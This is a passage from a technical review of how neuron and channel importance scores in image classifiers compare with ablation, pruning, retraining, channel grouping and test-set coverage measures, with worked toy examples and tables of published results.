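Gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of disabling a neuron if the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Removing one filter out of thousands often affects the rest of the network so little that the gradient barely changes.

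Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore liken one-at-a-time ablation to computing a discrete gradient, and regard the high correlation for gradient times activation as partly an artefact. Ablation-CAM, a heatmap method that *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes, relies on the same similarity to replace the gradient with ablation. It disables each channel and measures how far the class score drops per unit of activation.

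This kind of test can miss the contributions of neurons that can replace each other, as A and B can in the toy network from the first section. Gradient times activation gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0, 1.5 and 0.6, which are exactly how much the logit falls when each is disabled alone. Conductance gives them their shares of the logit, which are 2.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 0.6.

| Score | Correlation with one-at-a-time ablation | Top two neurons | Fall in the cat logit with both disabled |
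|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | C and D | 2.1 |
| Conductance | −0.38 | A and B | 4 |

Conductance scores seem misleading when the neurons are disabled one at a time, but disabling the two neurons that conductance ranks highest does more damage than disabling any other pair. Disabling neurons in the order given by gradient times activation still changes the decision sooner, because disabling its top-ranked neuron, C, is enough.

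For pruning, predicting the effect of removing a single filter is useful in its own right. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, define a filter's importance as the squared change in the network's loss when the filter is gone. To estimate it, they multiply each channel by a "gate" z, which is always 1, and compute the slope of the loss E with respect to the gate:

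importance ≈ (∂E/∂z)² = [Σₚ aₚ × ∂E/∂aₚ]²

The sum runs over the positions p of the channel, so this is gradient times activation, squared, with the loss in place of the logit. Molchanov and colleagues then set filters to zero one at a time and measured the change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet photographs. The rank correlation between estimate and measurement was 0.965 for ResNet-101, 0.999 for an 11-layer VGG network and 0.932 for DenseNet-201, whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers.

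The correlation depends heavily on where the gate is placed. Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from every channel, divides by a measure of the channel's spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a ResNet-18, the correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after this step and 0.275 with the gate before it. During training, the mean and spread come from the current batch of images, so multiplying a channel by a constant before normalisation changes almost nothing. The slope is then close to zero even for an important channel, which probably explains the low correlation.

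One-at-a-time scores also become outdated as other neurons are removed. In the toy network, disabling B alone has no effect, but disabling it after A has an effect of 4. Molchanov and colleagues saw the same problem when they removed filters from ResNet-18 without retraining it. Rankings computed once at the start did clearly worse than rankings updated after each round of removals, even when the initial ranking came from actual ablation, which measures each filter's individual effect exactly.

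### Predicting the damage from removing many neurons

Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well scores predict the effect of disabling a group of neurons. They used an MNIST classifier, with an all-black image as the reference. For each digit image, they found the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their reference values. They reset these neurons to their reference values and measured how much the difference between the top logit and the average logit changed. A method's error is the absolute difference between this change and the sum of the method's scores for those neurons.

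Neuron integrated gradients (the efficient form of conductance) and DeepLIFT both guarantee that the scores for a whole layer add up to the effect of resetting that layer, but the guarantee doesn't cover part of a layer. The table gives the average errors.

| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
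| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 blends | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 blends | 458.5 | 255.7 |

The default version of DeepLIFT reduced the error by about 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second, compared with neuron integrated gradients. This version of DeepLIFT uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers and the Rescale rule in the convolutional ones. RevealCancel splits min(y₁, y₂) in the same way as the Shapley value, which averages over cases where some neurons are missing. That may be why this version better predicts the effect of removing a group of neurons.

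The other methods performed almost equally. Averaging the gradient over many blends of a black image and the digit worked no better than using the gradient at the digit itself, and increasing the number of blends from 10 to 100 made no practical difference. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result elsewhere, because the plain gradient fails when a network saturates.

All the methods had to predict the effect of removing the same neurons, which makes this comparison fairer than the correlations on Inception. But it tests only whether the scores add up to the right total. If removing one neuron lowers the logit by 3 and removing another lowers it by 1, a method that scores them 1 and 3 makes no error, even though it ranks them in the wrong order. The experiment also selects neurons by how far their activations moved, so it doesn't test whether removing DeepLIFT's top-scoring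 neurons does more damage than removing random ones.

### The size of the weights

Many pruning methods score neurons by the size of their weights, which is easy to compute because it requires no images. Molchanov and colleagues tested this score on whole filters, ranking the filters of all layers together and comparing the score with the real change in loss when each filter was disabled. The table gives the rank correlations.

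| Network | Size of the weights | Gradient-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.965 |
| VGG, 11 layers | 0.812 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.932 |

In a small LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, removing the filters with the smallest weights first was no better than removing filters at random. One reason to distrust weight size is that, as the previous section showed, rescaling a ReLU filter can raise its weight score tenfold without changing the network's outputs.

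*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, a July 2026 study, examines LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class set of photographs. In this study, "neuron" means a single weight, one number inside a filter. Setting that number to zero cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the filter working, so the results do not show the effect of disabling a whole filter.

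The study ranks weights in two ways, by absolute value and by the damage from removing each weight alone. The top tenths of the two rankings share at most about 25% of their weights. In an appendix, the overlap reaches 42% for a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, so 25% is not a general limit.

The low overlap is weak evidence in large networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the study's CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. Most single weights probably change no decisions, so their order is largely due to chance, and a random order would produce a low overlap even if large weights were the important ones. The paper acknowledges that the effects of single weights are close to noise in large networks and describes this ranking as most reliable for LeNet.

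A second experiment changes a tenth of the weights at once, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing. As a control, it applies the same change to a random tenth, averaged over ten draws. These are the reported falls in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Network and operation | Largest 10% of weights | Next 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, add | 45.2 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
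| ResNet-18, subtract | 38.4 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-18, multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-18, divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, add | 33.8 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
| ResNet-50, subtract | 39.5 | 18.9 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-50, multiply | 66.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, divide | 71.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Multiplying or dividing changes large weights more than small ones, so the paper treats adding and subtracting as the fairer comparison. Even in that comparison, changing the largest weights did about four to eight times as much damage as changing random ones. The large weights matter as a group, though many of them may be individually dispensable.

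The paper describes the falls in accuracy as percentage points, which can't be right for all of them. It reports a fall of 72 percentage points for ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, where the network's original accuracy was only about 40%. The figures may be percentages of the original accuracy, which would not affect the comparison with the random control.

Many groups of smaller weights did less damage than the random group. A random tenth of all weights includes about a tenth of the largest ones, so this doesn't mean that small weights have no effect. On Mini-ImageNet, some groups of small weights did as much damage as groups of large ones under certain operations, but the paper treats this as an observation rather than an established effect.

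In the third experiment, the researchers set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Without the largest tenth, the two ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance. They recovered from losing any other tenth. The researchers then divided the largest tenth into narrower bands and found that removing a band near the top 0.1% caused the lasting damage. The ResNets recovered almost completely from losing the other bands.

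The paper warns that removing the largest weights takes away much of the network's capacity, so the failure to recover may not be due to those particular weights. It also gives no measure of variation between runs. Another possible explanation is that the ranking accidentally included the learned scale factors of batch normalisation, although the paper defines its weights as entries of filters, which would exclude them. ResNet-50 has about 27,000 scale factors, roughly 0.1% of its parameters, and they are usually much larger than filter weights. Setting them to zero would disable whole channels, and retraining could not switch them back on. Repeating the experiment on filter weights alone would show whether the scale factors caused the failure.

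### Disabling a part and training without it

Disabling a neuron shows whether the trained network relies on it, which can be true even if the task doesn't require that neuron. Suppose two neurons detect snow equally well, but the "ski resort" logit uses only one of them, with a weight of 4. When that neuron's activation is 1, disabling it lowers the logit by 4. A network trained without that neuron would learn to use the other snow detector and lose nothing, which would show that the task doesn't require it.

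*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) measured both for the same parts of a convolutional network. The network reads 4,096 positions along a simulated chromosome and labels each with one of two ancestral populations. It has nine blocks of layers. The convolutions can draw on 9 positions to label each one with only the first block, and on 2,049 with all nine.

Disabling the last eight blocks lowered accuracy by 35.11 percentage points, averaged over five levels of difficulty. Networks trained from the start with just the first block were only 4.23 points less accurate than the full network. Disabling makes the eight blocks seem more than eight times as valuable as retraining does. On real human DNA sequences, the losses were 29.19 points from disabling and 1.81 points from retraining.

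The normalisation layers inside the blocks cause this. In this network, they compute their mean and spread along the whole sequence, so every position receives a summary of all the others. Most sequences have a single label throughout, and for these the summary is nearly enough to determine the label. A network trained with one block learns to get the summary from that block's own normalisation. In the full network, the summary comes partly through the later blocks. Disabling them removes that part, while the remaining weights are still adapted to receiving it.

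Tian checked this explanation by changing only what the normalisation averages over, at one level of difficulty:

| Normalisation | Accuracy lost by disabling | Accuracy lost by training without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 |
| Over channels, separately at each position | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| Batch normalisation, with fixed values after training | 0.466 | 0.369 |
| Along the sequence, separately for each channel | 0.417 | 0.042 |
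| Along the sequence, for groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 |

Disabling the blocks reduces performance by about the same amount in every row. Training without them causes only a small reduction when the normalisation runs along the sequence, and a larger one otherwise, which strongly supports the explanation.

Disabling can also suggest a false trend. In another comparison, Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach and measured how much of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. When the blocks were simply disabled, this share fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest, which made harder tasks appear to rely more on those blocks. With retraining, the share fell only from 97% to 90%.

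An eightfold gap is unlikely in the usual image classifiers. The study removes groups of blocks, not single neurons, and the effect it reports depends on long runs of the same label. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation with fixed values after training, and in the table's row for that setting, disabling blocks overstated the loss by a factor of only 1.3. Classifiers that normalise each image by its own statistics could show a larger gap. Tian suggests repeating the experiment with normalisation that doesn't pool along the sequence, which takes one extra training run.

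Disabling neurons is the appropriate test for an importance score, because the score is meant to describe the trained network. For pruning, accuracy after retraining matters more, since people usually retrain the smaller network. Molchanov and colleagues removed 30% of ResNet-101's parameters while continuing to train it, and its error on ImageNet rose only from 22.63% to 22.65%. The original network may well have relied on many of the removed filters, but further training let the remaining ones compensate.

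## Whether single neurons are the right thing to score

Ranking neurons individually assumes that each has its own function, but a channel can have several unrelated functions or share one with other channels. Large contributions from different channels can also cancel. A score may therefore describe a single channel accurately and still be misleading about how the network produces its output.

### One channel, several features

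Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes such channels as a common problem in working out what the parts of a network do. For example, if a channel adds 3 to the "cat" logit on cats and 3 to the "truck" logit on trucks, a single importance score does not show that it has two roles. Disabling the channel to fix a fault with trucks would also make the network worse at recognizing cats.

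A popular explanation for polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels, so some features must share channels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic channels don't prove superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they can also arise when a layer has spare capacity. Suppose a layer detects fur (F) and wheels (W) with two channels, and the first outputs F + W while the second outputs F − W. Neither is "the fur channel", although the layer has enough channels to give each feature its own. The next layer can recover fur as half the sum of the channels and wheels as half their difference. On a photograph with F = 4 and W = 0, both channels output 4. Disabling the first leaves the next layer with 2 for fur and −2 for wheels, which halves the evidence for fur and creates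 false evidence against wheels.

According to the same review, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in trained networks. Chance may also contribute. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes research in which random starting weights aligned several features with one neuron early in training, and further training reinforced the overlap.

One remedy is to split a polysemantic channel into several channels, each of which can have its own importance score. Different concepts often reach such a channel through different channels in the layers below, so a 2025 method rewires the trained network, without retraining, to give each concept its own channel.

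### Large contributions that cancel

Suppose channel P outputs the brightness of a scene, plus 1 if there is a dog, and channel N outputs the brightness alone. The dog logit is 2P − 2N. On a photograph of a dog with brightness 5, P contributes 12 and N contributes −10, so the logit is 2. If the brightness rises to 8, the contributions become 18 and −16, but the logit is still 2. Both channels get large scores, mostly for brightness, which has no effect on the logit.

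Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, argues that convolutional classifiers combine their channels in roughly this way. Shu's method produces an image for each channel by passing the channel's activations backwards through the trained network. Small correctors along the way normalise the signal, and can only rescale or shift a whole map. Shu trained the correctors to make a weighted sum of the channels' images reproduce the original photograph.

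Most single-channel pictures showed the whole scene. For bird photographs in ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, one shared pattern accounted for an average of 77.4% of the pictures' energy (their summed squared pixel values), compared with at most 15.2% in randomised controls. Shu then multiplied each picture by its channel's weight for the correct class. The sum of the positively weighted pictures had 42.5% of its energy on the bird, as did the sum of the negatively weighted ones. This is about what an even spread over the image would give. Adding the two sums raised the share to 72.2%, because much of the background cancelled.

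These pictures are indirect evidence of what a channel carries. The backward pass depends on which lower neurons the photograph activated, and Shu trained the correctors to reproduce photographs, so a picture may show parts of the scene that hardly affect the channel. When Shu added a mild penalty for spread-out pictures, the pictures became more concentrated and still reproduced the photographs about as well, so the spread depends partly on the training. In a vision transformer, adding the two groups did not concentrate the energy on the object.

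Shu's ablation experiment is more direct. Shu marked the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph and ranked the last-stage channels by the share of energy in each channel's picture that fell on the tail. Shu then set channels to zero in that order on all the Birman test images. The table gives the average probability of "Birman", with 50 random orders as a control.

| Channels removed | Tail channels first | Random order | Tail channels last |
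|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The channels clearly differ in function, even if their pictures share most of a scene. But the experiment covers only one breed and one region. Ranking the channels by the cat's head, or by a piece of the background, would show whether the tail in particular matters.

Shu also compared two ways of choosing a small set of channels. One ranks channels individually by the strength of their activations. The other starts with the channel that varies most over the dataset, then repeatedly adds the one with the most variation not already explained by those chosen. If two channels with variances of 10 and 9 are nearly copies of each other and a third has an independent variance of 4, the second method picks the first and third channels.

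Shu trained new linear classifiers on the chosen channels. With 10% of ConvNeXt-Base's channels, joint selection, individual ranking and random choice all gave about 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.2% for the full set. With 2%, or 21 channels, joint selection gave 82.2%, individual ranking 80.2% and random choice 80.7%. On dog breeds with 2% of ResNet-50's channels, joint selection gave 81.2%, individual ranking 80.1% and random choice 54.9%. At 2%, joint selection, which allows for overlap between channels, beat individual ranking by only one or two points on both datasets. Individual ranking by strength was far better than random choice on dog breeds but slightly worse on CIFAR-100. As with the feature selection tests of conductance, these results don't show which channels the original network relied on.

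### Contribution decomposition

Contribution decomposition, or CODEC, scores single channels first and then looks for groups that act together. Melander and colleagues published it in March 2026 and applied it to ResNet-50 as follows:

1. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compute every channel's contribution to the highest logit, using integrated gradients for neurons with 10 steps. Sum the contributions over positions to get one number per channel.
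2. Keep the positive contributions and set the negative ones to zero.
3. For each layer, train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table of channels and images. This small network learns a dictionary of groups, called modes, and rebuilds each image's contributions from a few of them.
4. Find the modes that appear most consistently on images of each class.

A mode is a list of non-negative weights, one per channel. An image's loading for a mode measures how strongly the mode is present. With three channels, one mode might be (2, 1, 0) and another (0, 1, 3). If an image has a loading of 1 for both, its rebuilt contributions are their sum, (2, 2, 3). Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt contributions and the real ones. The dictionary had three times as many modes as the layer had channels, and the modes explained 85% of the variation in contributions on average.

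Melander and colleagues found that contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, so many channels that are active on an image evidently contribute little to its top logit. They measured sparsity with an index that is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is non-zero. The index for contributions rose with depth, so the decision depended on a smaller share of the channels in deeper layers.

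The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet its modes corresponded more closely to the classes than single channels did. Its modes also corresponded more closely to the classes than modes learned from activations did, particularly in the middle layers.

To test the modes, Melander and colleagues disabled either a mode's highest-weighted channels (ablation) or all other channels in the layer (preservation). For the class "black widow", they took channels from the two modes that best matched the class. Disabling 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left performance on other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could accurately classify only black widows.

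In tests across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fewer channels had to be disabled to stop the network from recognizing a class when modes were based on contributions rather than activations. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. The method also worked for dogs as a whole, which are not a single ImageNet class. Disabling the channels of all dog-related modes in late layers left the network unable to classify dogs, with little effect on other images.

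The preservation result is harder to interpret than the ablation result, because a network that labelled every image "black widow" would also be perfectly accurate on black widows and wrong on everything else. How often the network mislabels other images as black widows would show whether the preserved channels can recognise the spider.

The ablation tests show that contributions are a better basis for groups than activations, but not that groups are better than single channels. Testing this would require also disabling the same number of individual channels, chosen for having the highest average contribution to the class. These channels may overlap considerably with those in the group. For pandas, the channel weights in the best-matching mode had a correlation of 0.6 with the channels' average contributions on panda images.

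Results were weaker on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers that the layers update in turn. Melander and colleagues treated the patches as positions and the list entries as channels. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and their modes were better targets for ablation, but ablating them had a less specific effect than in ResNet-50.

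In the deeper half of the transformer, disabling the activation modes of these lists hurt other classes more than the intended one, even though activation modes followed the classes more closely than contribution modes did. A group can therefore indicate a class very well without supporting the network's decision for it. Melander and colleagues suggest that adding up contributions over patches may not suit transformers, which don't apply the same filter at every position as convolutional networks do.

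Grouping adds little computation. Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and training each autoencoder took 3 to 7 minutes.

### Channels that respond to absence

CODEC's second step can hide how a network rules classes out, because it discards negative contributions. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study neurons that encode the absence of a pattern, meaning adding the pattern to an image lowers their activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from a detector of the pattern and something else to activate it, such as another pattern or a positive bias.

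For every channel in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each, using either a random patch or one of the eight patches that activated the channel least. These are the average activations, measured before the ReLU:

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
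| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random patches did in all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts alone are not very surprising, because most channels have some negative weights and the experiment searches a large collection for the patches that suppress each one most. The size of the drop, which is more informative, was large in the last layer but smaller in ResNet-50's middle stages, where the least activating patches lowered one average from 0.47 to 0.38 and random patches lowered it to 0.45.

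Many of the channels that mattered for a class responded to that class and were suppressed by a similar one. For example, one channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers. Hesse and colleagues chose the published examples by hand. The full sets of patches show that some channels encode the absence of several different things, so a channel can be polysemantic in what suppresses it as well as in what activates it.

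They also tested the effect on predictions. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel in the last layer and pasted its eight least activating patches around the image's border. This changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another class, such as a Leonberger, also adds evidence for that class. When they prevented any neuron from becoming more active than it was without the patches, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random ones. Most of the original effect therefore came from new evidence for other classes. Suppression alone had a small but measurable effect, though these patches targeted only one channel per image.

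A neuron that provides evidence against a class can get a score of zero even when it is vital. Suppose neuron K detects long fur and neuron L detects a Leonberger's snout, and the "Border Collie" logit is ReLU(K − 2L). Other neurons supply the "Leonberger" logit.

| Photograph | K | L | Border Collie logit | Leonberger logit | Border Collie logit without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border Collie | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
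| Leonberger | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 |

Without L, the network misclassifies the Leonberger as a Border Collie. But L contributes nothing to the predicted class's logit on either photograph. It is inactive on the first, and on the second it matters only because it lowers the Border Collie logit by 1.6. A score that keeps only positive contributions would discard that effect.

Hesse and colleagues therefore propose also computing the scores for a class on images of other classes and looking for negative values. This takes much more computation when there are many classes, so they suggest using only images that contain a channel's least activating patches. Another option is to score the difference between the top two logits. In the example, L would contribute +1.6 to the difference between "Leonberger" and "Border Collie", so it could be found even with a positive-only score. Melander and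 colleagues computed contributions to such differences and found them about as sparse as contributions to the top logit, but they use the top logit in their main tests.

Ignoring what a network infers from a feature's absence can also leave a fault uncorrected. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, came with a colourful patch. They penalised the patch's influence on the "benign" output, but the network still classified only 17% of malignant lesions correctly when they came with a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the patch's influence on both outputs raised this accuracy to 43%.

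### Critical pathways

Another approach looks for a critical pathway, a small sub-network responsible for the decision on one image. Earlier work searched for pathways by pruning the network to as few neurons as possible while preserving its output. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows that this pruning can select neurons that had no part in the original decision.

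Pruning one neuron can activate another. Suppose neuron S outputs 2 on the original image, neuron R computes ReLU(2 − S), and both feed the logit with a weight of 1. R outputs 0, so the logit is 2. If pruning removes S, R's output rises to 2 and the logit stays at 2. The pruned network gives the right output, but it does so through R, which was inactive in the original network.

To show how many originally inactive neurons pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest contribution and never removes an inactive one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive before pruning.

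They also tested an existing method that multiplies each neuron's output by an adjustable gate and penalises large gates. When all the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. The share was much higher when the gates started at random values. The 69% figure is therefore possible under the pruning goal, but a sensible pruning method would not usually produce it.

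Khakzar and colleagues instead select neurons by contribution. They score each neuron by either the absolute value of its gradient times its activation or integrated gradients from a baseline activation of zero. They then rank the neurons of all layers together and keep the top share as the pathway. An inactive neuron scores zero either way, so it is left out whenever the cut-off is above zero.

Images generated to maximise the output with only a pathway active show what that pathway had captured. For a photograph of figs, pathways with 2% of the neurons produced images of figs when the neurons were selected by contribution. Most of the pathways from pruning produced something like noise, except those from the gate method with all gates starting at 1.

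They then used the pathways to find relevant pixels by freezing all other neurons at their original activations and computing the gradient for each pixel. In the remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10, where a lower area under the accuracy curve is better, pathways chosen with integrated gradients scored 0.574, while integrated gradients applied directly to pixels scored 0.741. Grad-CAM scored 0.584, so the pathways mainly improved on methods that score pixels directly.

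This kind of selection still scores neurons one at a time. In the toy network from the first section, a pathway selected by gradient times activation would omit neurons A and B, although the cat logit depends on the pair.

### The case for single channels

Single channels remain useful because the network's design fixes them. Two researchers who download the same trained ResNet-50 can both disable channel 494 of the same layer and compare results. This doesn't work with a separately trained copy, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. Modes depend on further choices, including the dictionary size and the loading threshold. In Melander and colleagues' tests, changing the random seed made almost no difference, but larger dictionaries produced more modes for the same classes, apparently with redundant information. Adding up all the modes for a class gave more stable results than counting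 them.

A channel is also easy to disable by multiplying it by zero, which requires no extra model, and the result shows how the trained network itself behaves. An autoencoder's modes leave some of the contributions unexplained, and even a mode with a clear meaning isn't guaranteed to be one the network uses as a unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that similar methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shu and Melander et al. both tested their ideas by disabling ordinary channels.

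Researchers can also check whether grouping is necessary by disabling two channels separately and then together, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. For P and N in the dog example, removing P lowers the logit by 12, removing N raises it by 10, and removing both lowers it by 2. The effects add up exactly, so signed single-channel scores are enough to predict the effect of removing the pair. For A and B in the toy network, the effects don't add up, so the pair needs its own test. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, which is too many to test on a large set of images. But the 20 channels ranked highest by a score that credits replaceable neurons, such as conductance, form only 190 pairs.

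## Using important neurons to judge a test set

Gerasimou and colleagues rank neurons to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's parts, such as its statements, that the tests run. If no test runs a statement, a fault in it will go unnoticed.

Nearly every image uses all of a convolutional network's arithmetic, so a single image would cover all of it. Researchers therefore measure coverage by counting neuron states. The earliest such measure, neuron coverage from 2017, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test image. It is very coarse. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *NPC* that a few images can bring it to 100%. A finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, splits each neuron's range of activations on the training data into k equal sections, often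 1,000, and counts the sections that the test images reach.

Both measures treat all neurons alike. Gerasimou and colleagues propose importance-driven coverage, which uses only the neurons that DeepImportance ranks highest and counts combinations of their activations.

### From activations to combinations

The method first collects each selected neuron's activations on all the training images and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that places a given number of centres so that the values lie close to them. The silhouette index determines how many clusters a neuron gets. For each activation, it compares A, the average distance to the other values in the same cluster, with B, the average distance to the values in the nearest other cluster:

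s = (B − A) / max(A, B)

The method averages s over all images and uses the number of clusters that gives the highest average. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1, 9 and 10 on four images. With the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the value 0 has A = 1 and B = 9.5, so its s is 0.89, and the average over all four values is also 0.89. Splitting 0 and 1 into separate clusters lowers the average to 0.44, because a value alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The neuron therefore gets two clusters. Dividing the range from 0 to 10 into equal sections would create several sections between 1 and 9 that contain no outputs from the training images.

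A combination consists of one cluster for each selected neuron, and a test image reaches the combination whose centres are closest to its activations. Coverage is then

coverage = (combinations that at least one test image reaches) / (all combinations)

If one neuron has centres at 0.5 and 9.5 and another has centres at 1 and 5, there are four combinations. An image with activations of 8 and 2 reaches the combination of 9.5 and 1, so coverage is 25%. A second image with activations of 9 and 1.5 reaches the same combination, so coverage stays at 25%. A third with activations of 0 and 6 reaches the combination of 0.5 and 5, which raises coverage to 50%.

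Six neurons with two clusters each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A test set that reaches 48 of them has a coverage of 75%, and it must contain at least 48 images, since each image reaches only one combination. The method needs a short list of neurons because with too many, every test set would have a coverage of practically zero. For example, the 84 neurons in the penultimate layer of LeNet-5 would give 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, combinations, and MNIST's 10,000 test images could reach at most 10,000 of them.

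In the experiments, each neuron had two to four clusters. Six neurons produced between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve produced between 4,096 and 69,984. A test set of 10,000 images can cover at most about 14% of 69,984 combinations, so coverage percentages are hard to compare between networks.

Ordinary images may also be unable to produce every combination. Suppose each of six neurons detects a different digit, and no two are active together on ordinary images. Those images then produce only 7 of the 64 combinations, one for each neuron and one with all six inactive. The other 57 require images that look like several digits at once, so a good test set of ordinary images would score only 11%.

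### Noise on relevant and on random pixels

Gerasimou and colleagues wanted a measure that rises more when new test images differ in ways that matter to the decision. For each test image, they made one copy with noise on the most relevant 2% of pixels (15 pixels on MNIST) and another with noise on the same number of random pixels. They added each set of copies to the original test set and measured coverage with six neurons. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

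| Network | Original images | With noise on random pixels | With noise on relevant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% ± 2.2 | 38.0% ± 2.5 | 38.8% ± 2.4 |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 64.2% ± 2.7 | 65.8% ± 2.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% ± 3.0 | 51.1% ± 2.9 | 52.1% ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% ± 1.3 | 37.9% ± 1.5 | 39.0% ± 1.4 |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% ± 0.7 | 26.0% ± 1.1 | 28.5% ± 1.1 |

Adding images can never lower this kind of coverage, so only the difference between the last two columns is informative. On LeNet-4 the difference is 1.6 percentage points, or between one and eight combinations, depending on the total number. If the runs were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.7 points. On Dave-2 the difference is 2.5 points, and chance would typically produce about 0.7.

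Noise on relevant pixels gave the higher figure in all five networks, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two kinds of noise had the same effect. The difference is therefore probably real, but small. Noise on random pixels alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the total rise on both LeNet-4 and Dave-2.

This experiment is circular in the same way as the one on activation distances, because relevance propagation chose both the neurons and the pixels. Noise on relevant pixels also lowered the networks' confidence more than noise on random pixels did. Most of the older coverage measures rose more with noise on random pixels, except on LeNet-1. Importance-driven coverage does behave differently from them, but a copy of a 7 with 15 noisy pixels is still the same 7, whichever pixels they are, so it is debatable whether either set of copies makes the test set more diverse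 in meaning.

### Adversarial images and other layers

Gerasimou and colleagues next added adversarial images from four established attacks to the MNIST test set. As a control, they added an equal number of noisy images, of which the networks still classified 97.4% correctly on average. This is the coverage with six neurons:

| Network | Original images | With noisy images | With adversarial images, lowest to highest |
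|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 36.3% | 37.9% to 43.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 62.0% | 62.8% to 66.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 48.1% | 49.8% to 51.6% |

Every attack raised coverage more than noise did, though on LeNet-4 the smallest difference was only 0.8 points. Some older measures rose much more. One, which counts the neurons that exceed their highest activation on the training data, rose from 13.8% to 83.2% on LeNet-5 under one attack. But plain neuron coverage on LeNet-1 was 23.8% for every set of images.

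The experiment supports the claim that coverage rises when someone adds images already known to fool the network. This is weaker than Gerasimou and colleagues' conclusion that their measure is effective in detecting misbehaviour. A tester needs to find unknown errors, and images that raise coverage may be ones the network classifies correctly, like most of the noisy images.

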